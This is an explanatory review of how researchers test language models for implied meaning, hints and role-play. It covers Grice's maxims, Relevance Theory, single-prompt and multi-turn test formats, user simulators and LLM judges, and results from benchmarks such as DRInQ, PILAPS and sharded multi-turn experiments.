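# Testing language models for implied meaning and role-play in multi-turn conversation

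## Implied meaning, hints and role-play in conversation

People often answer a question without stating the answer. Maya asks Leo, "Do you want to have dinner tonight?" and Leo replies, "I have an exam tomorrow." He doesn't mention dinner, but nearly everyone would hear a refusal. Linguists use the word *implicature* for what a speaker conveys in context without saying it outright. A listener who took Leo's reply only as information about his schedule, and kept waiting for an answer, would be giving it a *literal reading*.

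Researchers now test whether language models can follow this kind of talk, whether they act on what they have understood, and whether they can play a character over the course of a conversation. Korde and Resnik (2025), in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, use the dinner exchange as their example and cite one count in which 27% of question-and-answer scenarios included such indirect answers. People probably bring this habit to chatbots without deciding to, while models often default to literal readings, as Hota and Jokinen (2025) note in *Implicature in Interaction*.

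### From the exam to the refusal

The philosopher Paul Grice, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), gave the standard account of how a listener recovers such a meaning. Applied to Leo's reply, his pattern runs like this:

1. By the ordinary meaning of his words, Leo has said that he will sit an exam the next day.
2. Maya had asked a yes-or-no question about this evening, and at face value his sentence does not answer it.
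3. Nothing suggests that Leo has stopped cooperating, so Maya assumes that his sentence does bear on dinner.
4. Both of them know that students tend to study the night before an exam and that dinner takes up an evening. The exam bears on her question if Leo is offering it as a reason not to go.
5. Leo can expect Maya to see this, and he has added nothing to stop her. He therefore means that he is not coming.

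Hardly anyone works through these steps deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes people as mostly unaware that they process implicatures at all. Grice required only that an argument of this kind could replace the intuition; otherwise, he did not count the result as a conversational implicature.

The inference depends heavily on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives a similar example, in which Barb is asked whether she is going to a party and says that she has to work. If she had been asked what she was doing today, the same answer would have implied something else. She could also remove the implied refusal by adding that she might be able to leave early, which philosophers call cancelling. Leo could cancel his with "but I do need to eat." The difference between saying and implying also matters for honesty, because Leo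 has lied if he has no exam but has only misled Maya if he has one and intends to come to dinner.

### Grice's maxims and Relevance Theory

Maya's assumption that Leo is still cooperating rests on Grice's Cooperative Principle, the idea that speakers normally contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Grice placed four groups of maxims under this principle.

| Group | Maxims | One of Grice's examples | What the speaker implies |
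|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more so | A referee's letter for a philosophy job praises only the pupil's English and attendance | The pupil is no good at philosophy |
| Quality | Try to say what is true: nothing you believe false, nothing you lack evidence for | "X is a fine friend," of a man who has betrayed the speaker's secret to a rival | X is no friend |
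| Relation | Be relevant | "There is a garage round the corner," to a driver who has run out of petrol | The garage is open, or may be, and has petrol |
| Manner | Be clear: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly | A reviewer writes that a singer produced sounds corresponding closely to a song's score | The singing was dreadful |

A speaker can fail to follow a maxim in several ways. One who breaks it quietly is liable to mislead, while saying "my lips are sealed" openly opts out. Maxims can also conflict. Suppose a listener needs to know which town a friend lives in, and the speaker says "somewhere in the South of France." The speaker gives too little information because anything more would be a guess, and so implies that he does not know the town. A speaker can also *flout* a maxim, breaking it so blatantly that the listener looks for an implied meaning that would make up for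 the breach, as with the referee's letter. Korde and Resnik treat the exam reply as an apparent breach of Relation. It is similar to Grice's garage remark, where the breach disappears once the listener sees the connection.

The theory explains implicatures better than it predicts them. "Some athletes smoke" usually suggests that not all do, because a speaker who knew that all did should have said so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same reasoning would make the sentence suggest that not even several do, which speakers hardly ever mean. People can also imply things without cooperating. A defendant asked whether he was in the bank can imply that he wasn't by replying that he took his mother to the hospital that day. Grice accepted that the list of things a remark might imply can be open-ended, which may be the most awkward point for anyone writing a test. Leo could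 mean no, or not tonight, or only if we are quick. A scoring key with one right answer is therefore fair only where people agree on that answer.

*Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) explains implied meaning without Grice's maxims or Cooperative Principle. In this theory, a remark is more relevant the more worthwhile conclusions the listener can draw from it, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. When someone speaks to us, we expect the remark to be worth that effort and to be the most relevant one the speaker is able and willing to make. The listener therefore starts with the easiest interpretation and stops at the first one that meets this expectation. Maya wanted to know about dinner, so the fact about the exam isn't relevant enough by itself, and she goes on to infer a refusal. Critics object that nobody can measure the conclusions or the effort, so the theory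 explains implicatures only after the fact, much as Grice's does.

### Five abilities that tests run together

A test built on Leo's reply could measure any of five abilities, and a model that succeeds at one may fail at the others. The simplest to test is recognising an implied meaning when asked about it. The evaluator shows the model the exchange and asks what Leo meant.

Testing whether a model notices a hint unprompted is harder, because any question about the hint gives it away. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) approaches this through needs that a user has implied but not stated. In one example, a user asks what goes into a design review package and mentions in passing that the coordinator is out this week. The absence leaves some of the work without an owner and may delay the schedule, but the user asks about neither and may not be hinting at all. In Wilson and Sperber's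 example of this difference, a guest who quietly leaves an empty glass in the host's line of sight gives evidence of wanting a drink, while a guest who waves the glass communicates the wish. Only what a speaker means can be an implicature, so a benchmark of unspoken needs includes more than hints.

A model may recognise an implied meaning and still fail to act on it. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which users' requirements change during the conversation, separates failing to recognise a conflict from failing to do anything about it. In one scenario, a beginner's spreadsheet for tracking stock grows, request by request, into a system with barcode scanning, live updates across several sites and demand forecasting. The user then asks for a timeline to build it all within a couple of months. A reply fails if it remarks on the size of the project but supplies the timeline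 anyway. *VakyArth* (2026), a set of tests in Indian languages, uses translation to examine the same gap. It includes multiple-choice questions about what an utterance means, and also a task in which the model must translate the utterance into English and use the implied meaning without being asked for it.

A speaker can also give hints. Grice imagines two adults talking in front of a child, one of them speaking obscurely enough that the child won't follow but clearly enough that the other adult will. Implied meaning of this kind, sometimes intended for only part of the audience, is called *subtext*. Producing it requires judging what each listener knows, which isn't necessary when picking the right paraphrase from a list.

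The remaining ability is keeping to a *persona*, the identity a model is told to adopt. A persona can affect what the model appears to know as well as its tone. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses models to imitate students in maths tutoring, and gives each imitated student a profile that grades every concept from well known to not yet introduced. The model has to keep acting as if it doesn't know the concepts that the student hasn't learned. Role-play can also conflict with the other abilities. If the evaluator casts the model as a friend who never takes a hint, playing the part faithfully means missing Leo's refusal and booking the table.

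### One exchange in four formats

The shortest test puts the two lines from Maya and Leo in a message and adds, "Does Leo mean yes or no?" This is a *single-prompt test*, in which one message contains everything the model needs, including the question. Korde and Resnik work with items like this. The evaluator controls every word, can repeat the item exactly and can score the answer mechanically. But the closing question signals that there is something to interpret, random guessing would get half the items right on average, and the answer doesn't show how the model would have replied to Leo.

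A *transcript question* is a single-prompt test that asks about a dialogue between other people, usually with more context. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression (2026)* contains a typical item. Betsy, asked how a friend's performance at a talent show went, says, "Alex sang a song," and the reader chooses between four accounts of what she meant: that the performance was dull, that Alex sang a song, and two distractors unrelated to the question. For Leo, the options might be that he is declining, that he has an exam, that he enjoys exams and that he dislikes Maya's cooking. The extra length lets the evaluator include context that changes the answer. If Leo said ten lines earlier that he always eats out the night before an exam, his reply sounds like a yes. However, the model is still only reading other people's conversation, and the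 question still directs it to the line that matters.

In the next format, the model plays Maya. The evaluator writes a *system prompt* (instructions placed before the conversation) telling the model that it is Maya, that it shares a flat with Leo and that it would like company at dinner. The evaluator also prepares a *fixed history* of several *turns* (a turn is one message by one party), including Maya's invitation. The last turn is Leo's "I have an exam tomorrow," and the model must write what Maya says next. "Shall I book for eight?" follows the literal reading, whereas "Good luck! How about Friday?" acts on the refusal. The evaluator never asks what Leo meant, and every model responds to the same history. The format doesn't test how the model would have shaped the earlier conversation, since it must continue from an invitation it didn't write, and the test ends before Leo can react. Harfi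 and colleagues build their histories by running each conversation once with a single model, then have other models write replies only at the turns they intend to score. They acknowledge that a more forthcoming model might have changed the earlier conversation.

In a *live conversation*, a second model called a *user simulator* plays the human side. It receives Leo's circumstances and aims and writes his messages as the conversation unfolds. If Maya suggests Friday, he accepts, but if she books a table, he might hint more broadly by adding that the exam starts at eight in the morning. In Dou and colleagues' setup, the simulator writes from private information about the user, a description of the user's style and the conversation so far. The tested model sees the conversation but not the private information, which it has to infer.

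When a simulator plays Leo, the evaluator still controls his situation but no longer his exact words. If the simulator says "No, I have to study", the refusal is explicit and the test no longer measures whether the model understands implied meaning. Chen and colleagues guard against this by using fixed rules to choose the user's next action and a language model only to phrase it. Even a simulator that avoids this mistake may not behave like a person. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences (2026)* argues that evaluators often check only whether simulated conversations lead to the same verdicts as real ones, and not whether the simulated users behave like real users.

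If *u* is a user's message and *a* is the model's reply, a model about to reply for the third time sees *u*₁, *a*₁, *u*₂, *a*₂ and *u*₃. With a fixed history, the evaluator supplies all five. In a live conversation, the model wrote *a*₁ and *a*₂ itself, and *u*₂ and *u*₃ depend on those replies. Chen and colleagues also run two arrangements in between. In a replay, the user's messages are copied unchanged from an earlier conversation, while the model writes its own replies. In what they call fixed disclosure, templates supply the prescribed facts turn by turn, without a simulator. A replay can stop making sense because the user's messages don't adapt to the model's replies. For example, Leo might keep explaining how early his exam starts after Maya has already proposed Friday.

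*Open Tabular Insight Extraction (2026)*, a paper on data-analysis systems, describes the choice as one between replicability and realistic, adaptive interaction. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation (2026)* calls the need for live conversation "largely a question of cost." That view is perhaps easier to accept for an interpreter, whose speakers have their own goals, than for Maya, whose next message largely decides what Leo will say.

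### Instructions and judges

In any of these formats, the evaluator can add a *steering prompt*, text around the test that tells the model who it is, how to read or how to answer. The instruction to be Maya is one example. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) uses a short summary of Grice's theory or of Relevance Theory, placed before questions about what characters in a story meant. A steering prompt often goes in the system prompt, but it can also go in the same message as the question. It leaves the model's internals unchanged but affects what the evaluator is measuring. Hota and Jokinen, who prompt models to attend to implied intent, therefore do not treat their results as a pure measure of the model's own competence.

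Evaluators need only an answer key to grade yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers, while Maya's next message could take many acceptable forms. They commonly use an *LLM judge* for such open-ended replies, a language model that scores another model's replies against a *rubric*, the written criteria for a good reply. In the example of Leo's exam, the rubric might require the reply to treat the invitation as declined, so a reply that sets a time for tonight would fail. Harfi and colleagues finalize each rubric before the model answers and withhold the user's persona and style from the judge, so that a reply cannot earn credit merely for matching the user's tone.

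## Testing implied meaning with a single prompt

A few lines of story, a question and a list of possible answers are enough to test whether a model recognises an implied meaning. Tests like this need no user simulator or LLM judge, and they provide much of the published evidence about language models and implicature.

### How evaluators build an item

*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* includes a second version of its talent-show item, in which Betsy answers the question about Alex with "Danny's performance was excellent." The intended answer is that she doesn't want to talk about Alex's performance. The literal option repeats her words, and the two silly options (she likes talent shows in general, she is in love with Alex) are unchanged. Since both versions describe the same situation, a model that gets only one right probably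 has trouble with the other type of reply. Most of the effort goes into writing the wrong answers, which help show how a model failed. A model that picks the literal option has parsed the sentence but missed what it implies, whereas one that picks the option about love has failed to follow the story.

The format's main attraction is this degree of control, which also applies to the people whose answers serve as a comparison. Each item needs only one short reply, so even a test with hundreds of them costs little to run and score. Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, defend multiple choice on similar grounds and add that it shows which wrong meaning a model selected. They concede that a model's own replies in dialogue would be a better measure, and describe their test as a minimum threshold.

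A score from such a test may still underestimate or overestimate how well a model handles implied meaning in conversation. Korde and Resnik point out that people seldom ask each other what an indirect answer meant and just carry on talking. A model's training data therefore presumably contains many conversations that continue from a hint and few questions about what a hint meant. A model might then handle the example of Leo's exam better when playing Maya than when answering a test question about it. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) gives a reason to expect the reverse. It compares how well models judge whether language is appropriate, as listeners, with how well they produce appropriate language, as speakers. Many did better as listeners. On one task the small model Mistral-7B scored 2% as a speaker and over 30% as a listener, though larger proprietary models showed a different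 pattern.

### Yes-or-no questions and their answer keys

The best-known test of this type, from *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022), uses exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther asks Juan to her party on Friday and he responds, "I have to work." The researchers added "which means no" to one copy of each exchange and "which means yes" to another, then compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two texts. The model passes if it gives the text with the right ending a higher probability. The texts differ by a single word, so little besides the implied meaning can explain a difference in probability. The method is lenient, because in this example "no" only has to be more likely than "yes", not the most likely next word. The researchers could not obtain probabilities for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so they had those models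 write their answers.

They ran 600 items in six wordings, and five people answered each item. The human average was 86.2%, and guessing would give 50%. Models trained only to predict text mostly scored around 55% to 60%. GPT-4 scored 81.8% without examples and 86.5% when the prompt included five examples with written-out reasoning. Korde and Resnik repeated the test with later models, adding a four-word reminder to some prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85.6% without examples and 89.0% with five, so the human average no longer separated people from the better models.

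The result depends partly on how the evaluator extracts an answer. Ruis and colleagues showed an older model, text-davinci-002, both completed texts side by side and asked which was coherent. This ought to be easier, but without examples the model's accuracy fell from 71% to between 49% and 59%. Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, scored models by their answers and also by surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a model finds the words. Models were about as accurate as people when scored by their answers, but scored lower by surprisal. Scoring by probability can also favour the model. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans*, re-examined a claim that models trail people in understanding simple statements. They argue that the earlier comparison overestimated people and underestimated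 models. When they used probabilities, Llama-2-70B scored close to the maximum.

Korde and Resnik suggest another use for probabilities. A speaker can cancel an implied refusal without contradicting himself, so a model that has recognised the implicature should assign a higher probability to "but I'll come anyway" after "I have to work" than after "No, I can't." They could not test this on the leading models because the developers don't release the necessary probabilities.

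#### Doubtful labels

The 600 items came from a dataset that Elizabeth George and Radhika Mamidi published in 2020. They took the dialogues from practice papers for an English-language test and from film scripts, and linguistics undergraduates labelled them. Korde and Resnik looked at some of these labels and disagreed with them. In one item, a speaker asks, "Have you found another school for the children?" and the reply is, "We're still shopping around." The item is labelled yes, although most readers would surely conclude that they are still looking. In another item, from *A Few Good Men*, the question is "Did he ever fall back on a run?" and the answer is "All the time, sir." The label is right, but the answer is direct, so it contains no implicature. Korde and Resnik add that the scripts may well be in the models' training data.

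Ruis and colleagues themselves found 30 of the 600 items on which at most one of the five participants agreed with the key, and they judged 18 of these labels to be wrong. For example, the key gives "no" as the meaning of "I'm drowning in work" in reply to "Are you busy?" If those 18 were the only errors, a reader who understood every exchange would score 97%. Other items lower that score further because the key accepts only one of several sensible readings. A difference of two or three percentage points between a model and the human average is therefore hard to interpret.

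Removing the doubtful items changes what the test measures. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests by many contributors, used the same dataset but dropped exchanges that its contributors considered ambiguous. Human participants in Ruis and colleagues' study scored 92.8% on the 411 of their items that BIG-bench had kept and 71.9% on the 189 that it had dropped. Ruis and colleagues object to the pruning because all implicatures are ambiguous to some degree, and people usually understand them anyway. In one dropped item, someone asks to borrow a hundred dollars and hears, "Is this supposed to be some kind of a joke?" Participants had no trouble understanding that this meant no. But they struggled with another dropped item, in which "Sorry. I should've come to see you first" is supposed to mean that the speaker has finished sightseeing.

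Some messages may have no single correct interpretation. Hota and Jokinen asked 51 people to sort 30 messages to a chatbot by what the writer implicitly wanted: information, guidance or a response to a feeling. Agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Everyone chose the same label for one message, but only 43% chose the most popular label for another. GPT-4o matched the most popular label on 26 of the 30 messages, but when fewer than half of the people chose that label, it's not obvious that a different answer should be marked wrong. Lombardi and Lenci (2026), in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, criticise comparisons between people and models for assuming one correct interpretation.

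### DRInQ: one question, several contexts

Arai and Ren deal with this by keeping only items on which people agree. Their benchmark also reverses the design of the talent-show item by keeping the speaker's words the same and changing the situation. For example, a stern father who asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is gaming is ordering her to stop playing, but a panicked student who asks worried classmates the same question is confessing that he hasn't done it.

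A typical item has a timid house guest asking, "Don't you feel cold?" of a host who is sitting beside an open, drafty window. The model chooses among five meanings:

- You should put on a jacket.
- That was a cruel thing to do.
- Please close the window.
- I'm offering to turn on the heater.
- I would like to know whether you feel cold.

Each wrong answer would fit the same question in a different scene, so a model can't succeed by ruling out nonsensical answers or matching words. One option is always the literal reading of the question.

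GPT-4o wrote most of the test material. Arai and Ren chose 30 everyday questions, which the model expanded to 300. They then gave it an intention, such as scolding, offering or apologising, and asked it to write scenes in which the question would carry that intention. It could decline if no such scene was plausible. A pool of 62 annotators judged the results, and Arai and Ren kept an item only if at least four of five annotators chose the same meaning, which left 819 items. The meaning they agreed on became the correct answer, even where it differed from the intention GPT-4o had been given.

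For their main comparison, they used 400 hard items from this set. The twelve models scored between 0.45 (GPT-5 Nano) and 0.67 (OpenAI's o3), while people averaged 0.88 and guessing would give 0.20. GPT-5 scored 0.62, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.65. Requiring a written explanation before the answer raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 0.56 to 0.62 but made little difference for most of the other models.

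#### How the choice of hard items affects the gap

Arai and Ren picked some of the 400 items because models and annotators tended to disagree on them, and others because people had rejected the meaning GPT-4o intended. Choosing items on which models disagree with people lowers the models' scores by design. The four-of-five rule also raises the human score. If the human average comes from the same annotations used to select the items, it can't be below 80%.

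GPT-4o scored 82% on the full set of 819 items, compared with 62% on the 400 hard ones. That is about 147 errors on the full set and about 152 on the hard items alone. A subset can't contain more errors than the whole set, so the two runs must have differed in some way. Still, nearly all of GPT-4o's mistakes seem to have been on the hard items. If the human average is about the same on both sets, the gap between GPT-4o and people shrinks from 26 points on the hard items to about six on the full set.

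The hard subset is still useful because it separates models that would look alike on easy items and provides enough errors to study. But comparing 0.62 with 0.88 gives a poor estimate of how often a model misreads an ordinary question. The selection may also have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage relative to its competitors, since some items were included because people rejected GPT-4o's reading.

#### Hostile readings and four extra instructions

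Arai and Ren describe two recurring mistakes. The first is interpreting a remark as hostile when people do not. In one example, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but the model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." The second mistake is giving too much weight to a detail. In another example, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, for the volume to be turned down. People chose "Please lower the volume", but the model chose an apology for not considering the child's love for music.

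They then wrote instructions to counter these mistakes. A charitable prompt told the model not to assume malice without evidence, and a conservative prompt told it to ignore details not clearly relevant to the question. A reasoning prompt told it to work out what the question meant out of context, then how the context changed that meaning, and only then choose an answer. A fourth prompt combined all three. On the full set, GPT-5 Nano improved from 41% to 73% at best, and GPT-5 Mini from 71% to 81%, almost level with GPT-4o. The reasoning prompt helped most, and larger models' scores hardly changed.

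There is reason for some caution about the size of the smallest model's gain. Arai and Ren wrote the prompts after studying errors on the same benchmark, so the gains might be smaller on new questions. GPT-5 Nano also started with a lower score on the full set (41%) than on the hard items (45%), where the prompt included three worked examples. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from understanding what the task required rather than from better judgement about people.

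### PILAPS: from written items to television dialogue

DRInQ's scenes are a sentence or two long. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, ask whether models do as well when the implied meaning comes from a longer exchange. Their benchmark has 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese, and they gave it to eight models. Each language has three sets:

- 165 purpose-written items, most of them very short stories. John finishes a race far ahead of everyone and his friend laughs, "You are so slow!"
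- 60 "extended" items from sitcoms, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese.
- 718 brief yes-or-no exchanges.

The brief exchanges make up three-quarters of the benchmark and come from the George and Mamidi dataset, whose labels are doubtful. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strongest model, averaged 97% on the purpose-written English items but 86% on these two-choice questions. Wrong or debatable labels could well explain part of that difference. Cao and colleagues report each task separately, so the brief exchanges don't dominate the results.

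The purpose-written items come from *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, in which Hu, Floyd and colleagues compared people and models on seven phenomena. For the sitcom items, Cao and colleagues chose the three phenomena on which that study had found models furthest behind people: humour, irony and maxims (replies that break one of Grice's rules to make a point). They condensed the scenes and replaced the characters' names but otherwise kept the scripted wording. In one example, when someone suggests a massage to a man with a stiff neck, he says that he relishes the thought of a stranger rubbing oil on him. The model must infer that he hates the idea.

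| Task | Purpose-written: average of eight models | Television: average of eight models | Television: Gemini 3.5 Flash | Television: native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English humour | 61% | 42% | 78% | 66% |
| English irony | 66% | 54% | 95% | 85% |
| English maxims | 68% | 53% | 87% | 79% |
| Chinese humour | 59% | 42% | 85% | 66.5% |
| Chinese irony | 66% | 52% | 95% | 90% |
| Chinese maxims | 58% | 49% | 90% | 91% |

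Average accuracy across the three tasks fell from 65% to 50% in English and from 61% to 48% in Chinese. Every model did worse on television dialogue in both languages. After adjusting for model size, model origin and prompt wording, Cao and colleagues estimate that the odds of a correct answer roughly halved.

The models compare better with native speakers than those averages suggest. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat native speakers on five of the six tasks and scored one point lower on the sixth. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched them on English irony and beat them on Chinese humour. Four of the eight models are small by current standards, with eight billion parameters or fewer, and they pull the average down. The human baseline is also modest, since it comes from ten Cambridge students per language who were told to go with their first natural interpretation.

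It's also unclear how much of the fall is due to the longer dialogue. The native speakers answered only the television items, so we can't tell how far people's scores would have dropped. The sets also differ in other ways, since Cao and colleagues wrote new wrong answers for the television items. In the humour task, the right answer is the line the sitcom's writers chose. For example, Jake has just broken up with his girlfriend, and when a friend tells him to look on the bright side, he asks what that is. "Only nine more months to Comic-Con" counts as right, and "You will find someone better soon" counts as wrong. A model that had seen the script would have an advantage, even with the names changed. Gemini's largest leads over native speakers were in humour, at 12 and 18 points, though this may only mean that it is good at jokes.

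The television items are long, but each is still a single prompt with a question about a transcript of other people's conversation. PILAPS therefore compares shorter texts with longer ones and does not test what happens when a model takes part in the conversation.

### Too literal, or reading in too much?

Cao and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type and found that literal readings were the most common. These made up 79% of errors on the purpose-written English items and 66% on the Chinese ones. On television dialogue, the shares were 52% and 47%. Arai and Ren, by contrast, report models that read too much into what is said. Both findings are unlikely to hold for models in general unless the tests influence which mistake a model makes.

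The wrong answers offered strongly affect which errors a model makes. In the race item, they are that John is not a good runner, that he needs new running shoes and that he needs a new computer. If a model misses the irony, only the first of these is plausible. On the purpose-written irony items in English, 94% of errors were literal. A model can hardly err on these items by reading too much into a remark, because the correct answer is non-literal and none of the wrong answers is a plausible over-interpretation.

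DRInQ has the opposite slant. Only one of its five options is the literal meaning of the question, and the other four are indirect meanings. When people choose the literal meaning, every wrong answer reads too much into the question. In both of Arai and Ren's examples, people stay close to the literal meaning, taking an offer to carry shopping as an offer and a request to lower the volume as a request.

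The way GPT-4o wrote the scenes adds to this. Arai and Ren instructed it to make the hidden intention "true and obvious", so an expression such as the parent's sheepishness is probably there as a clue. On what they call the hard baseline subset, people's preferred answer matched the intended one only 27% of the time, so a reader who recovered exactly what the writer intended would fail most of those items. People's judgement is still the better standard for a chatbot, because its users' expressions and circumstances aren't scripted. But some of these errors seem to come from assuming, as a good exam candidate would, that every detail is there for a reason.

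The models Cao and colleagues tested seem to lean somewhat towards literal readings, and item design can't fully explain this, because native speakers answered the same television items. Literal readings made up a larger share of the models' errors than of the native speakers' on all three tasks in both languages. The difference was small for English maxims (65% against 60%) and very large for Chinese irony (76% against 15%), although the native speakers made only 20 errors on that task.

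The leaning toward literal readings may belong mainly to weaker models. Gemini 3.5 Flash made only six of the 805 classified errors on the purpose-written English items. On the Chinese television items, it was the only model whose largest group of errors was not literal readings. These made up 17% of its errors, but it made only 18 errors in total there. Arai and Ren's examples of over-reading come from o3 and a Claude Haiku model, which are stronger than most of the models in PILAPS. Perhaps models first learn to infer meaning beyond the words and then have to learn when not to, but these numbers are too small to establish that. Evidence from a building task also counts against a general literal default. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models followed instructions that left out details a cooperative speaker would expect them to fill in. GPT, Claude and Gemini models filled in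 these details as intended in 98%, 92% and 89% of cases, respectively.

A test can detect both mistakes only if the literal answer is sometimes right. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (Brglez and Vintar, 2025) adapted such a test into Slovene, and a fifth of its items were literal remarks. GPT-5 got 97% of these right, slightly more than people did, so it wasn't finding hidden meanings everywhere. A model that took every remark literally would do just as well on these items but fail the others, whereas GPT-5 matched people, at 92%, on remarks that break the maxim of Quality, such as irony and metaphor. It did worse when a speaker implied something by giving too little or too much information, scoring 66% against 81% or more for people. Plain remarks are an easy check on over-reading, however. A harder check would be to add a detail like the sheepish expression to scenes where people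 still take the question at face value, and see whether the model's answer changes.

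## Giving the same task in one message and over several turns

Cao and colleagues' television dialogues differed from their short written stories in more than length, and comparisons between single-prompt tests and live conversations can be confounded in the same way. If a model scores 85% on the single-prompt test and 60% in conversation, the conversations may have contained harder tasks. To measure the effect of conversation itself, an evaluator has to give the model the same task twice, with the same information, and change only whether that information comes in one message or over several turns.

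Researchers have compared giving a task in one message with giving it over several turns, mostly using programming, arithmetic and database queries, where software can check the answer. These experiments measure how much worse a model performs when it learns what the user wants a piece at a time. That drop in performance would also affect any test that hides hints in a conversation. The experiments don't test whether a model understands hints, because the users state their requirements outright.

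### Sharding: one instruction in several pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, introduced a method called *sharding*, which splits an existing test instruction into small pieces. One of their examples is a school maths problem about a boy called Jay, who is making snowballs. The original gives all the facts at once, while the sharded version has five pieces:

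1. How long will it be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

Two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which is eight an hour, so Jay gains 20 − 8 = 12 an hour and needs 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours. A model that answers after the fourth piece hasn't yet been given the melting rate, so it will probably answer 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours. That answer is reasonable at that point, but the model makes a mistake if it keeps the three hours after the last piece, perhaps adding a little time for melting instead of redoing the calculation.

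The researchers used GPT-4o to propose the pieces and reword them to sound conversational. The first piece had to give the overall goal, the others had to make sense in any order, and the full set had to preserve everything needed for the answer. The researchers then ran each instruction ten times in its original form and ten times with the pieces joined, and repeated the joined version with the pieces shuffled. They discarded an instruction if either joined version scored below 80% of the original's score, and reviewed the remaining ones by hand.

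In the conversation, a user simulator (GPT-4o-mini) has all the pieces and reveals at most one per turn. It picks the piece that best fits the conversation, so if the model asks how many snowballs Jay needs, the simulator can answer 60. The tested model isn't told that more information is coming. Whenever a reply contains an answer, the system extracts and scores it, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out. The model is credited with its best attempt, which favours the conversation because a model that receives the whole problem in one message has only one attempt.

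#### What the joined condition rules out

The main comparison is between the original instruction and the same task given in pieces over a conversation. A third condition puts all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list, which checks whether the rewording lost a fact or made the problem confusing. Models given the list averaged 95.1% of their score on the original instruction, so rewording can explain only a small part of the drop in scores in conversation. Three of the weaker models scored lower on the list, between 86% and 92% of their original results.

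The user simulator takes part only in the conversation, so the list can't be used to detect its mistakes. Laban and colleagues therefore inspected a few hundred conversations and found that such mistakes disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2% of them.

The list also can't show whether the harm comes from having several turns or from having to reply before all the facts are in. In an additional translation experiment, the user supplied a ten-sentence German document two sentences at a time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they received it all at once. A model can translate each pair of sentences on arrival, and later pairs seldom change the right translation of earlier ones. Several turns therefore don't seem to be harmful in themselves. The harm occurs when a later message changes what the whole answer should be, as the melting does.

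### How far scores fall

Laban and colleagues ran 15 models on six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. They simulated more than 200,000 conversations, including single-message ones. Every model did worse on every task when it received the instruction in pieces over several turns.

Their introduction describes this as a fall from 90% to 65%, or 25 points. That would be a relative drop of 28%, but the abstract gives an average drop of 39%. The first version of the paper had a third figure, 35%, in the caption to its opening chart. The version that Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has 39% in both the abstract and the chart but keeps the 90% and 65%. The 39% is the figure to use, since averaging the relative losses of the 15 models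 reproduces it. The 90% and 65% don't match an average over the six tasks, because even the best model averaged only about 78% with the full instruction and none reached 50% in conversation.

#### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per model and condition, because a model can give different replies to the same message. If *S* is the set of scores *S*₁ to *S*ₙ from *N* runs of one instruction, each between 0 and 100, they define three measures:

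- average performance: *P* = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₙ) ÷ *N*
- aptitude: *A* = the 90th percentile of *S*
- unreliability: *U* = the 90th percentile of *S* minus the 10th percentile of *S*

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in its good runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. The researchers calculate both for each instruction, then average each measure across instructions.

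They illustrate the difference with ten imaginary problems, each attempted ten times. Given full instructions, a model solves nine of them every time and never solves the tenth, so *P* is 90, *A* is 90 and *U* is 0. In conversation, *P* falls to 60. If the model solves six problems every time and never solves the other four, *A* also falls to 60 and *U* stays at 0. But if it solves the same nine problems, each in six or seven of ten attempts, *A* stays at 90 and *U* rises to 90.

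The real results were closer to the second pattern. Aptitude fell by about 15% (the paper's text says 16%), from roughly 76 to 65, while unreliability rose by 112%, from roughly 24 points to 50. Stronger models were more reliable than weaker ones when given the full instruction at once, but all the models were about equally unreliable in conversation.

These measures are crude when an answer is simply right or wrong, as in four of the six tasks. A model that solves a problem in two of ten attempts gets an aptitude of 100 for it, the same as a model that always solves it. A small fall in aptitude therefore means only that models could still sometimes solve most of the problems in conversation, and they may have failed them much more often than not.

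Reducing the randomness in the models' replies didn't solve the problem. Unreliability was still around 30 points when temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero for both the tested model and the simulator. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

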